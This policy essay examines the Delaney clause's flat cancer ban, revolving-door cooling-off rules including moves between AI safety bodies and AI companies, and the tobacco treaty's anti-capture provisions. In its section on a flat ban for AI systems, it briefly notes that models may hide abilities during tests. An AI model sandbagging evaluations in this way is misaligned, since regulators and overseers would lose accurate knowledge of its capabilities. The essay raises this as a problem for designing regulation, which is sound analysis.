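Under the Delaney clause in US food law, if FDA finds that a food additive causes cancer in people or animals, it can't approve the additive for any use or in any amount. The clause has only one stage, whereas US bank regulators must act in stages as a bank's capital falls and have some choice at most of them. Companies, and sometimes regulators, have tried to soften the clause since the 1970s. Courts rejected two of these attempts, and Congress approved two others. The dye Red No. 3 stayed in food without any change to the clause, because FDA did not apply the clause to that use for 35 years.

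### One finding, one result

James Delaney, a New York congressman, chaired a committee on the growing use of chemicals in food (Open Casebook). The FDA had allowed small residues of Aramite, a pesticide that caused cancer, and Delaney said this had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked". Judge Schroeder (1992) quotes the remark in *Les v. Reilly* as evidence of what Congress wanted. The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 adopted Delaney's wording, under which no additive can be "deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. Congress passed a nearly identical clause for dyes in 1960.

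For hazards other than cancer, FDA asks whether it can be reasonably certain that an additive will do no harm, considering how much of it people consume. FDA could approve a preservative that damages the liver at 100 milligrams a day if nobody eats more than 0.1 milligrams a day. If the preservative instead caused tumors at 100 milligrams, FDA would have to reject it, even if it prevented far more illness from spoiled food than it could cause.

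The clause lets FDA judge whether a test was suitable and whether it showed that the substance caused cancer. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary in 1960, told Congress that this was all the judgment the science could support, because nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. If that changed, he said, his department would ask Congress for more discretion.

### Saccharin

In March 1977 FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, after a Canadian study found bladder tumors in rats fed very large amounts of it. Saccharin was then the only low-calorie sweetener on the US market. The Calorie Control Council, an industry group, paid for newspaper advertisements against the ban, and many diabetics and dieters wrote to Congress. That November, Congress put an 18-month moratorium on the ban and required a warning label instead. It kept renewing the moratorium for more than 20 years.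 Scientists eventually concluded that the rats' tumors came from a process that does not occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

Industry paid for much of the campaign, but many voters wanted the same result and later research supported them, so this is a poor example of capture. Congress also left the clause itself in place for additives, although seven members asked for a review of whether it needed changing and the Comptroller General of the United States (1981) offered several alternatives.

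### Two courts refuse an exception

The next attempts came from regulators. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, by former FDA chief counsel Cooper, describes how the agency grew more confident in quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how likely a given exposure is to cause cancer. In 1986 FDA approved two dyes that had caused cancer in laboratory animals, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics applied to the outside of the body. A panel of government scientists put a user's lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 19 billion for the first dye and one in nine million for the second. FDA argued that it had inherent authority to disregard risks this small, and suggested one in a million as the general limit. The cosmetics trade association had asked for the approvals and supplied its own risk assessment.

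Public Citizen sued. Judge Williams (1987), in *Public Citizen v. Young*, agreed that the risks were trivial. By the industry's figures, eating one peanut containing the permitted amount of a natural mold toxin every 250 days would carry nine times the risk of the more dangerous dye. But the court ruled against FDA "with some reluctance", because Congress had made the ban follow automatically from the finding.

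After the litigation began, FDA also argued that a substance posing only a trivial risk to people might not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, even if it had caused cancer in animals. The court rejected this too, since it would have let FDA create the same exception by redefining "induce cancer." The trade association asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Although the government had lost in the lower court, it opposed the request in the Justice Department's brief, *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen*, and the Supreme Court declined.

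The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar argument about pesticides. At the time, processed food could contain as much of a pesticide as the raw crop was allowed to, and anything above that counted as a food additive. If the limit for grapes was 2 parts per million, raisins with 2 parts per million were legal, but raisins with 6 came under the Delaney clause. In October 1988 the EPA listed four pesticides as carcinogens but kept its approvals for them because it considered the risk negligible. One was benomyl, which it allowed on raisins and tomato products.

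Several individuals petitioned EPA in 1989 to withdraw the approvals and took it to court when it refused. Public Citizen, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the labor federation AFL-CIO joined the case on their side, and the pesticide makers' association joined on EPA's. Schroeder and two other judges ruled for the petitioners in 1992. EPA had argued that an exception would make the system more sensible, but the court answered that "it is for Congress to direct" any change. Bills to allow negligible risks were already before both houses.

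### The pesticide law of 1996

Four years later, Congress gave industry the change it wanted. The Food Quality Protection Act, which passed with no votes against it, took pesticide residues out of the legal definition of a food additive. For both raw and processed food, EPA now had to be reasonably certain that a residue would do no harm, which allowed it to accept a negligible risk of cancer. The Delaney clause still applied to food additives and dyes, although some newspapers reported that Congress had repealed it.

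The 1996 law was stricter than the old one in other ways. It generally required an extra tenfold margin of safety for children and made EPA review all its existing limits. *Les v. Reilly* probably helped environmental groups get these terms, because without a new law EPA would have had to withdraw more approvals. Even a rule that Congress later relaxes can therefore help its supporters bargain over its replacement.

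### Red No. 3

FDA's order in the Federal Register (2025) traces the official history of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in candy, cakes and some medicines, back to 1907. A study published in 1987 found that high doses caused thyroid tumors in male rats. In 1990 FDA accepted this finding and ended the dye's use in cosmetics and in drugs applied to the skin, but still allowed it in food and in medicines taken by mouth.

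The same finding under the same law led to a ban in cosmetics but not in food because the procedures for ending the two approvals differed. The cosmetics approval was provisional and expired unless FDA renewed it, so FDA could end it by doing nothing. The food approval had been permanent since 1969, and FDA had to act to revoke it.

The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, petitioned FDA about food dyes in 2008. In 2022 it joined 20 other organizations and three individuals in filing another petition, which asked whether the Delaney clause applied to Red No. 3. Opponents replied that the rats' tumors had little relevance to people and that the doses were too high. One opponent asked for an advisory committee.

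FDA largely agreed with them about the risk. It estimated that people consumed at most 0.25 milligrams of the dye per kilogram of body weight a day. Rats showed no relevant thyroid effects at 35.8 milligrams per kilogram, more than 140 times as much. FDA considered the dye safe by its ordinary standard, but concluded that the clause required a ban "as a matter of law" and that a committee had nothing to decide. FDA (2025) gave food companies until January 15, 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug makers until January 18, 2028.

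The ban will change what companies sell, but FDA says it will do little for public health. Companies also had another reason to change their recipes, because in 2023 California passed a ban on the dye in food that takes effect two weeks before the federal one.

### Petitioners, courts and Congress

In each of these later cases, someone had to make the regulator apply the clause, even though it seems automatic. Public Citizen challenged the approval of the two cosmetic dyes, and individual petitioners challenged the four pesticides. FDA had made the necessary finding on Red No. 3 by 1990 but did not act on the food approval until consumer groups used their legal right to demand a decision.

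A right to petition is much weaker when the agency can miss its deadline without consequences. The statute gives FDA at most 180 days to decide a petition about a dye. FDA had formally accepted the petition on Red No. 3 by February 2023 but took almost two years to decide it. Temporary permissions can also outlast their original term. In 1960 Congress let companies keep using existing dyes for two and a half years while they finished safety tests, but allowed extensions. Three dyes, including Red No. 3 for some uses, still had provisional approval in 1987, and the court that refused an exception for trivial risks let those extensions stand.

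Methylene chloride, a solvent that causes cancer in laboratory animals, shows how much easier a flat ban can be to justify. FDA (2026) announced in November that it was revoking approval for the solvent in inks that mark fruit and vegetables, in response to a petition from environmental and health groups. The animal evidence was enough to justify this under the Delaney clause. Two months earlier, an appeals court had struck down an EPA rule that prohibited 40 of 53 uses of the same solvent (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*), after a challenge by industry (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). EPA had issued the rule under a different law, which requires the agency to justify its restrictions by the degree of risk.

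The comparison makes the Delaney clause look more effective than it is, because produce-marking ink matters much less to industry than the uses EPA tried to prohibit. Decaffeinated coffee is a harder test of the clause. In December 2023, the same groups asked FDA to withdraw approval for methylene chloride in food, including its use to remove caffeine. FDA was still considering the petition in June 2026 (Brown, 2026, *FDA Weighs Next Steps on Decaf Solvent Rules Following New Comments*).

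States can act while FDA delays, as California did on Red No. 3, but Congress may take that option away. Food manufacturers are lobbying for a draft House bill that would limit new regulations (Chu, 2026, *Food industry lines up behind House bill to deflect RFK Jr*). Marler (2026) argues in *Publisher's Platform* that the draft would override state food laws even where no federal rule replaced them.

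### Better tests and smaller risks

Critics object most that the ban's reach grew as science improved. In the 1987 case, the cosmetics association said that scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958. By 1978 they knew of 37, and of more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. Chemists also learned to find much smaller traces in food. Suppose a residue of one part per million carries a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000, and the risk falls in proportion to the dose. At one part per billion, the risk is one in 100 million. Once laboratories can detect parts per billion instead of only parts per million, the ban covers a risk a thousand times smaller, even though its text has not changed.

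This happened most directly with drugs for farm animals. Congress allowed carcinogenic drugs in animal feed if an approved test found no residue in the meat, so the rule grew stricter as tests improved. In a 1995 opinion, reproduced on the Medical and Public Health Law Site, the Justice Department advised that FDA could not treat a detected residue as "no residue" just because the risk was small.

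A strict rule about one hazard can also increase the total risk. Williams gave the example of a company that may not use a dye with a one in 20 million risk of cancer, so it switches to one with a one in 10 million risk of some other toxic effect. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) called a similar problem the "Delaney paradox". The clause could bar a pesticide because it became concentrated in processed food, while allowing a more dangerous one that did not.

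Flemming originally defended the clause on the grounds that nobody could identify a safe dose. That defense no longer holds for Red No. 3, since regulators in several countries agree that the rat tumors have little relevance to people. Congress also thought dyes had so little value that the public would lose almost nothing if a harmless one were banned by mistake. This is a good argument for a flat ban on dyes, but not on pesticides or sweeteners.

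Another argument for a flat ban is that it leaves companies less to lobby over. A risk assessment depends on assumptions about exposure and the effects of low doses, and the company that wants to sell the product often supplies some of them. Under a flat ban, the company has nothing to negotiate once the regulator has made its finding. The benefit depends on how often regulators would otherwise have accepted risk estimates that were too low, which nobody has measured.

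### A flat ban on a class of AI systems

A law that bans a class of AI systems has to define the class, and the definition will probably depend on a measurement. This is a problem for a bill to ban superintelligence, because someone must decide when a system qualifies.

Suppose a law bans any model "found to be capable" of helping someone build a biological weapon, and a model gives useful help in one of every 10,000 attempts. Testers who make 100 attempts have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If cheaper testing lets them make 30,000 attempts, the chance rises to 95 percent. The model would become illegal without becoming more dangerous, much as better chemistry brought smaller residues under the food rules.

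AI measurements can also become worse at detecting risks over time. Models may hide abilities during tests, which carcinogens cannot do, and fixed computing thresholds go out of date.

Legislators could reduce the first problem by writing a rate into the law, such as one success per 1,000 attempts under a specified test. They would then need a way to update the test as people found new ways to defeat safeguards. If the regulator could only add tests, industry would have less chance to weaken the ban, but the ban might eventually cover harmless systems. If it could also remove them, companies would lobby over the choice of tests. A reasonable compromise would be to let the regulator add tests but require it to publish its reasons and get a second agency's consent before removing one.

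The law must also specify what to test. In 1984 a court let the FDA approve a dye containing an impurity that caused cancer, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. Similarly, if a ban covered only individual AI models, a developer could avoid it by combining several permitted models into a system with abilities that none of them has alone.

Outsiders would find it harder to enforce an AI ban than the Delaney clause. Consumer groups could cite published rat studies, but only the developer may have access to a model it has not released, so a right to petition would need to include access to test results. Federal courts also usually require people who sue to show a concrete injury, which is difficult when the harm is a future catastrophe. Two years is too long to wait for a decision about a model already in use. The history of Red No. 3 suggests making permission temporary,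 so that it lapses if the regulator misses its deadline.

The timing of a ban may matter more than its wording. Congress suspended the saccharin ban within nine months because millions of people used the product and had no substitute. If AI systems were banned before anyone built them, there would be no users to defend them, although the companies hoping to build them would still object.

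## Cooling-off periods for officials

Even a flat ban depends on an official to make the finding that triggers it, and that official may hope to work later for a company the ban affects. Cooling-off periods are meant to limit the harm from this conflict of interest. There is fairly good evidence that they keep some people from lobbying in the first year or two after leaving office, but much less that they make regulators stricter. The American and British rules have both been easy to get around.

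### Favors before leaving, contacts afterwards

The revolving door might bias a regulator in two ways. Officials who want a job at a company may be lenient toward it while still in office. Once they leave, they can sell their new employer access to former colleagues.

A rival view is that the prospect of an industry job makes officials stricter. Law firms that defend companies against the government want lawyers who have won difficult cases, so government lawyers can attract job offers by winning them. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, call this the "human capital" hypothesis and refer to currying favor as "rent seeking".

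A cooling-off period mainly addresses the sale of contacts. If an official expects to earn $200,000 a year more in industry for ten years, a one-year ban on working there would still leave a gain of $1.8 million, which is a strong reason to please a future employer. Most American bans are weaker than that, because they let former officials take the job immediately and only forbid them to contact certain people.

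### The American rules and their gaps

The main federal rules are in a criminal statute, which *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws for Federal Personnel* (Maskell, 2012) traces back to 1872. Bank examiners have a separate rule.

| Who | How long | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Any executive branch employee | For life | Represent someone before the government on a specific case or contract they worked on substantially |
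| Any executive branch employee | Two years | The same, for cases that were only under their responsibility |
| Senior officials | One year | Try to influence their former agency on any matter |
| Cabinet members and other very senior officials | Two years | Try to influence their former agency or top officials anywhere in the executive branch |
| Senators | Two years | Lobby Congress |
| House members and senior congressional staff | One year | Lobby Congress, or for some staff only part of it |
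| Senior bank examiners | One year | Take pay from a bank they examined |

The lifetime ban covers particular cases and generally does not cover rule-writing. A mid-level official who drafted a rule on AI testing could therefore leave and lobby the same agency to weaken the rule. Former executive branch officials may also lobby Congress as soon as they leave.

All the bans except the one on bank examiners allow advice behind the scenes. When Robert Khuzami, the former head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not represent its clients before the commission for a year. Project On Government Oversight's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he could still tell his new colleagues how to deal with the commission.

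Former officials' advice can be very valuable to lobbying firms, even if they don't register as lobbyists. People generally have to register only if they spend at least 20 percent of their time for a client on lobbying. In *Shadow Lobbyists*, d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023) studied former officials who work at lobbying firms without registering. A firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when one of them joined, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Shadow Lobbyists Run Rampant in the Swamp*, about as much as a typical registered lobbyist from Congress brought in. The contact bans apply whether or not a person registers, but breaches are hard to notice without registration.

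Even registered lobbyists attract little scrutiny. The news company McClatchy found nearly 120 former members of Congress and senior staff on lobbying teams that targeted their old chamber during their cooling-off periods. Being named on the lobbying forms did not prove that they had made illegal contacts themselves, the Miami Herald reported. Former senator Russ Feingold said the law meant little without enforcement and wanted congressional officials to review the forms and refer suspicious ones to prosecutors.

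The rule for bank examiners is the strictest because it bars them from taking a job with a bank they examined for one year. Congress ordered the rule in 2004, and the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) extends it to consulting and directorships. It applies to people who were a bank's senior examiner for at least two months of their last year in government, according to the eCFR's *One-year post-employment restriction*. California has a similar one-year employment ban for members of its privacy board.

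Presidents have added longer bans by executive order, but these are easy to cancel. Bill Clinton required senior appointees to accept restrictions that generally lasted five years, then revoked the order three weeks before he left office. Donald Trump's 2017 order also lengthened cooling-off periods, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* describes. He revoked it at the end of his first term. Both presidents released their own appointees just as the restrictions were about to matter to most of them. Repealing a statutory ban would at least have required Congress to agree.

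### How the prospect of a job affects officials

Several of the best-known studies concern the revolving door itself and don't test whether a cooling-off period helps.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists generated immediately fell by 24 percent, and the drop was long-lasting. Their knowledge of law and policy had not changed, so the drop must largely reflect the value of the connection. A contact can evidently stay valuable for as long as the person is in power, which is often much longer than a one-year ban.

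The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners were also lenient toward other firms near their later employer, which suggests they wanted to please anyone who might hire them in that city. This is hard to explain if examiners favored their later employer only because they understood its technology better, and went to work there for the same reason. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. The extra patents were also worse, with broader claims and fewer citations from later inventors.

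deHaan and colleagues found the opposite at the SEC. They followed 336 government lawyers who handled civil lawsuits between 1990 and 2007. Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012) reports that lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the commission had tended to be tougher than their colleagues. They were more likely to name a chief executive as a defendant or refer a case to criminal prosecutors.

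Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight objected in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that former SEC employees often contact the agency long before a case reaches court. If they persuade the SEC to drop an investigation, no lawsuit follows, so their influence is missing from the study's count.

Both findings may be right, because the two jobs give officials different ways to impress an employer. Everyone in the business can see a government lawyer win a lawsuit, but when a patent examiner approves a doubtful application, mostly the applicant notices. An AI regulator that tests unreleased models would do much of its work in private, so its staff would be more like the patent examiners. Publishing the test results would give them more reason to build a reputation for finding problems.

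An official can show skill and do favors at the same time. Political Science Now's *Exit Strategy* describes a study of congressional staff who later became lobbyists. The members they worked for got more legislation done, but also gave lobbying firms more access.

### What cooling-off periods have changed

In 2007, after the Jack Abramoff corruption scandal, Congress tightened the lobbying rules for its former members and staff. Senior staff had faced a one-year ban since 1989, but enforcement had been weak. The new law required Congress to notify departing staff of their restrictions and publish the details. It barred senior Senate staff from lobbying anyone in the Senate for a year, while House staff only had to avoid the offices or committees they had worked for. The bill also doubled senators' cooling-off period to two years, but House members kept theirs at one after a revolt that nearly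 defeated the bill, according to Public Citizen's *The Atlantic Talks to Craig Holman About The Revolving Door*.

The ban covered staff who earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary. Drutman and Cain (2013), in *Congressional Staff and the Revolving Door*, compared them with staff who earned between 60 and 75 percent, using records from 2001 to 2011. After 2007, the share who became lobbyists within a year of leaving fell more in the covered group. The effect was much larger in the Senate, which suggests that a ban should cover a whole institution. But lobbying firms began to hire more of the senior Senate committee staff who earned just below the ban's threshold. The Election Law Blog quotes an earlier draft of the paper, in which the law had a much smaller effect on whether staff ever became lobbyists.

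Staff can influence their own pay, which weakens the comparison. The ban starts at $130,500, or 75 percent of a member of Congress's $174,000 salary. *Sorting for K Street*, by Wirsching, found that staff salaries clustered just below that threshold after the law took effect. One staff member reportedly turned down a raise, saying, "I don't want to get this extra lobbying ban." In an average year, 1.5 percent of staff left to become lobbyists, and dropping below the threshold raised a person's chance of doing so by about two percentage points.

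This can make a ban look effective when it has changed nobody's career. Suppose there are 100 people on each side of the threshold, and ten in each group plan to become lobbyists. Four of the ten covered by the ban arrange to be paid slightly less, which moves them below the threshold. The share of future lobbyists is now 6 of 96 in the covered group, or 6 percent, and 14 of 104 in the other, or 13 percent, but the total is still 20. Drutman and Cain's result is therefore probably too favorable to the law, although we can't tell by how much. LegiStorm's *Revolving Door in Congress* counted 866 members and staff who left Congress for lobbying in 2025.

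Some federal regulators accept lower pay to avoid a cooling-off period. The one-year ban for senior executive branch officials depends on a salary threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined nearly two decades of federal employees' pay records and found that salaries in 35 agencies clustered just below that threshold. The researchers estimate that 31 percent of the staff they studied in those agencies gave up an average of $11,000 to stay under it. The SEC was exempt from the ban until 2013, and its staff's salaries began to cluster only after the exemption ended, so the ban was almost certainly the cause.

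These agencies also issued fewer rules, and the rules cost companies less. That fits the theory that officials who want industry jobs are lenient, but the agencies also differed in other ways. In later work on the careers of senior regulators, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that those who moved between government and industry enforced the law more strictly. The salary records show convincingly that officials care about being able to use their contacts, but not how that affects their decisions.

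*What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) tests the effect on regulation more directly. It compares electricity prices in US states that adopted such laws at different times between 1960 and 1996 with prices in states that had none. If the laws made utility commissioners less friendly to power companies, electricity should have become cheaper. Prices for industrial customers were 5 to 9 percent lower in the first four years after adoption, with no clear effect after that. Prices for homes and shops did not clearly change.

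Even the temporary effect is uncertain. Industrial prices in these states were already about 4 percent lower in the year before the laws passed, though that gap could be due to chance. Law and Long suggest that the effect may have faded because power companies switched to other forms of influence, such as campaign contributions, or because commissioners eventually had to let prices catch up with rising costs.

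*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison of states, found that before cooling-off laws, 6.1 percent of departing state legislators registered as lobbyists within a year and 9.4 percent within two. The laws lowered the first figure by 3.9 percentage points and the second by 5.4. Registrations in the second year alone fell from about 3.3 percent to 1.8 percent, even though most of the bans last only one year. They would have risen if legislators had simply waited for the bans to end. Some former legislators may have advised clients without registering, which the study could not measure.

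Fisman and colleagues also describe work by Brancaccio and Kang (2025) on state officials who handle municipal bonds. After states restricted the jobs these officials could take, the bonds became simpler, which suggests that the banks selling them had less influence. This and the short-lived fall in industrial electricity prices are the best evidence that such laws change officials' decisions, though neither result concerns a safety regulator.

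### The British committee

Britain relied on the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments for fifty years. Former ministers had to ask its advice before taking a job within two years of leaving office, and it normally told them not to lobby the government during that time. It published its advice but could not punish anyone who ignored it. In 2023 Boris Johnson told the committee he was becoming a newspaper columnist about half an hour before the newspaper announced it. The committee called this a clear breach but could only write to the government.

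Officials could follow the rules and still lobby once their cooling-off period ended. David Cameron resigned as prime minister in July 2016 and became an adviser to the finance company Greensill Capital in August 2018, just after his two-year period ended. In 2020 he repeatedly texted ministers, asking them to let the company into a government lending program. The Treasury refused, but he got a hearing that few companies of Greensill's size could have expected.

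The government abolished the committee on October 13, 2025. The prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards now handles former ministers, while the Civil Service Commission handles senior officials and political advisers. Former ministers who seriously break the rules are expected to repay their severance pay. This is the first real penalty, but it is small. A cabinet minister receives about £17,000, which a company could cover with a slightly higher fee.

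Rishi Sunak became a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, days before the committee closed. As prime minister until July 2024, he had hosted the first international AI safety summit and set up the institute that tests AI companies' models for the British government. The committee was concerned that the companies might appear to gain unfair access and influence. It told him not to lobby the British government for them until two years after he had left office, not to advise on government contracts, and not to use confidential information from his time as prime minister. Sunak said he would advise on broad economic and geopolitical trends rather than British policy, and would give his pay to a charity he had founded.

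The ban on lobbying ended in July 2026. There is no sign that he broke it, though it would be difficult to find out.

### Other moves between governments and AI companies

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, became Anthropic's head of national security policy. In Britain, the committee published the conditions it set for Sunak. US agencies usually give departing officials ethics advice in private, so the public can't easily learn which restrictions apply to whom.

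Both Americans served under President Biden and left around the time President Trump took office. If Blanes i Vidal and colleagues' finding about senators also holds for presidents, the two Americans' contacts lost much of their value when the administration changed. Anthropic probably wanted their expertise more than their access.

Other officials moved long after any cooling-off period would have ended. George Osborne, Britain's finance minister until 2016, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to run its program of partnerships with governments. In January 2026 Meta appointed Dina Powell McCormick as its president, eight years after she had left the White House.

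Cooling-off periods after office also do nothing about people who arrive from industry. Michael Kratsios went from a government technology post to a job as a managing director of the data company Scale AI, then returned to government in 2025 as head of the White House science office. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before she joined Britain's AI Security Institute, and in 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. *Conflicted Regulators*, a 2026 study of SEC staff described in Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, suggests that loyalty to a former profession can last longer than the usual cooling-off period of one or two years, though it weakens as people gain experience in government.

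By Carpenter and Moss's test, none of these moves is evidence of capture unless it changed a policy. They mostly show that governments and AI companies want to hire the same few experts.

### What a ban costs in recruits

A regulator that needs experts from industry may lose them if they can't go back. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise and served shorter terms. In state legislative races, Fisman and colleagues found that the laws reduced new candidates from 0.92 to 0.78 per race, with the largest drop among independents and moderates, and that more incumbents then ran unopposed.

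Kalmenovitz and colleagues expect a much smaller effect on federal agencies. In their model, ending the one-year ban would increase recruitment by only 0.1 percent. It would also increase leniency by 1.3 percent, which would save companies about $457 million a year in compliance costs. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* gives somewhat different figures from another version of the study, but the effect on recruitment is also tiny. These predictions come from a model of the whole federal workforce, where few people could earn as much in industry as an AI researcher can.

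The cost of a cooling-off period to an official depends heavily on whether the law bans contacts or jobs. Suppose a researcher who could earn $1 million a year at an AI company gives up $1.6 million by working for the regulator for two years at $200,000 a year. A one-year ban on contacting the agency would hardly matter to her, since her next employer wants her for research. But a one-year ban on working for any AI company would cost her another $800,000 if she earned $200,000 elsewhere.

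An AI regulator could therefore ban all its former staff from contacting it and reserve employment bans for the few people who decide whether a company may release a model. The law should define both groups by duties rather than salary, because officials have shown that they can adjust their salaries. The regulator could also pay former officials during their employment bans. Paying 20 people $200,000 a year each would cost $4 million annually, far less than a lenient decision could be worth to a developer.

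The rule for bank examiners would be harsher in AI than in banking, where an examiner barred from one bank can apply to thousands of others. If there were five frontier developers and an evaluator had tested models from all of them, a similar rule would bar that person from working at any of them for a year. Assigning each evaluator to one or two developers would avoid this, but those evaluators would grow closer to the companies they test.

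Federal cooling-off rules also don't cover the staff of private auditors, who would do much of the checking under several of the AI bills. Since 2002, federal law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a public company whose chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit within the previous year. An AI law could similarly bar a verification organization from assessing a developer that had recently hired one of its assessors. With so few potential customers, the organization would have a strong reason to restrict such moves in its employment contracts.

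## Two treaties that were meant to bind governments at home: tobacco and ozone

The last of the five devices for protecting a restraint is an international commitment, usually a treaty. A treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, called its parties. It can oblige their legislatures to pass certain laws, and it can give judges and campaigners a standard to hold their governments to. Some treaties restrict trade with countries that have not joined. Most require governments to report to one another, which makes it harder to hide a retreat.

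The tobacco convention depends mostly on campaigners and publicity. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, adds trade restrictions and fixed deadlines. A US law requires regulators to act faster whenever the parties bring those deadlines forward. The ozone treaty has clearly worked better, but it had an easier task.

### Keeping tobacco companies out of health policy

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, has more than 180 parties. Parties must require health warnings on at least 30 percent of the main surfaces of a cigarette pack within three years, and ban tobacco advertising within five years if their constitutions allow it. The United States signed the convention in 2004 but has never ratified it.

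Article 5.3 directly addresses regulatory capture by requiring governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's commercial and other interests, both when they make it and when they carry it out, in ways consistent with their national law. It was the first provision of its kind in an international treaty, according to *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*.

WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which the parties adopted in November 2008, start from the principle that the industry's interests and public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Under them, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. Governments should refuse voluntary agreements with the industry and any policy it has helped to draft, and should keep its employees off health policy committees and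 delegations to the convention's meetings. Under similar guidelines for technology companies, California's legislators should not have signed the letter that the Chamber of Commerce had drafted against the privacy agency's rules.

The guidelines are milder on the revolving door. They recommend that officials tell their institution if they plan to work for a tobacco company within a set period after leaving, but they don't recommend banning such moves.

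Article 5.3 is binding, but its guidelines only encourage parties to follow them "to the extent possible in accordance with their national law". Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) argues that parties must at least take the guidelines into account when deciding what the treaty requires. Even on that reading, a government could consider the advice and reject it. The group's *Essential Elements of FCTC Article 5.3* therefore recommends national laws that let citizens' groups sue to enforce the rules.

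Domestic law gives Article 5.3 more force. In 2019 Kenya's Supreme Court rejected a challenge by British American Tobacco to regulations that, among other things, limited contact between the industry and public officials. But *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) reports that only nine countries have put the article into their tobacco laws.

### From health ministries to parliaments

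The index scores 100 countries on how well they resist tobacco companies, and a lower score means less interference. Of the 90 countries it also covered in 2023, 46 had got worse, 34 had improved and ten had not changed.

Most countries in the index reported that the industry had no formal seat in policymaking. When companies failed to stop a health ministry, they often turned to the legislature. In Slovenia, lobbyists wrote the justification for delaying plain cigarette packs, and members of parliament copied it into the notes on their bill. Malaysia's health ministry wanted to ban tobacco sales to anyone born from 2007 onward, but parliament dropped the clause, and the deputy health minister admitted that the industry had lobbied successfully against it. The attorney general had also doubted the clause was constitutional, so lobbying was not the only obstacle. Uganda has written Article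 5.3 into its tobacco law, yet in 2025 a parliamentary committee invited British American Tobacco's local subsidiary to comment on tobacco taxes.

The guidelines cover all branches of government, but in many countries they are harder to apply to members of parliament, who have separate rules of conduct. Drafters of a similar rule for AI would need to state explicitly that it covers legislators.

The three countries with the worst scores were the Dominican Republic, Switzerland and the United States, none of which had ratified the convention. That could mean the convention helps, or that countries where tobacco companies are already powerful don't join. Japan and Georgia are parties to it but scored only slightly better.

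These scores are rough. Civil society groups in each country assign them using public information, so a country that publishes its officials' meetings may look worse than a secretive one. Assunta works for an organization that campaigns against industry interference, and the index measures how closely governments follow the rules the organization prefers, not the effect on smoking.

New Zealand shows how little the convention can do about repeal. In 2022 its parliament banned tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onward, but a new coalition government repealed the ban in early 2024, before it took effect. New Zealand fell from second place to 53rd in the *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dela Rosa, 2025). Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index* also mentions tax cuts that benefited Philip Morris and people moving between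 politics and lobbying.

The convention had never required a ban of this kind, so New Zealand could repeal its ban without breaking a treaty commitment. Ministers also had their own reason to repeal it, since they had said that tobacco tax revenue would help pay for income tax cuts. The index made the repeal more visible abroad but did not undo it.

### Did the convention reduce smoking?

Countries adopted more anti-smoking measures after they joined the tobacco treaty. *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention* (Gravely, Giovino and colleagues, 2017) followed 126 countries and counted how many had adopted each of five measures at the strictest level.

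| Measure at the strictest level | Countries in 2007 | Countries in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes of at least 75% of the retail price | 3 | 28 |
| Smoke-free public places | 7 | 35 |
| Large warnings with pictures | 7 | 32 |
| Bans on advertising and sponsorship | 4 | 16 |
| Help with quitting | 10 | 20 |

By 2014 the average country had only about one of the five measures, and 51 countries had none. Each additional measure was associated with a fall of 1.57 percentage points in the share of people who smoked. The figure dropped to 0.94 points after Gravely and colleagues adjusted for region, income and membership of the convention.

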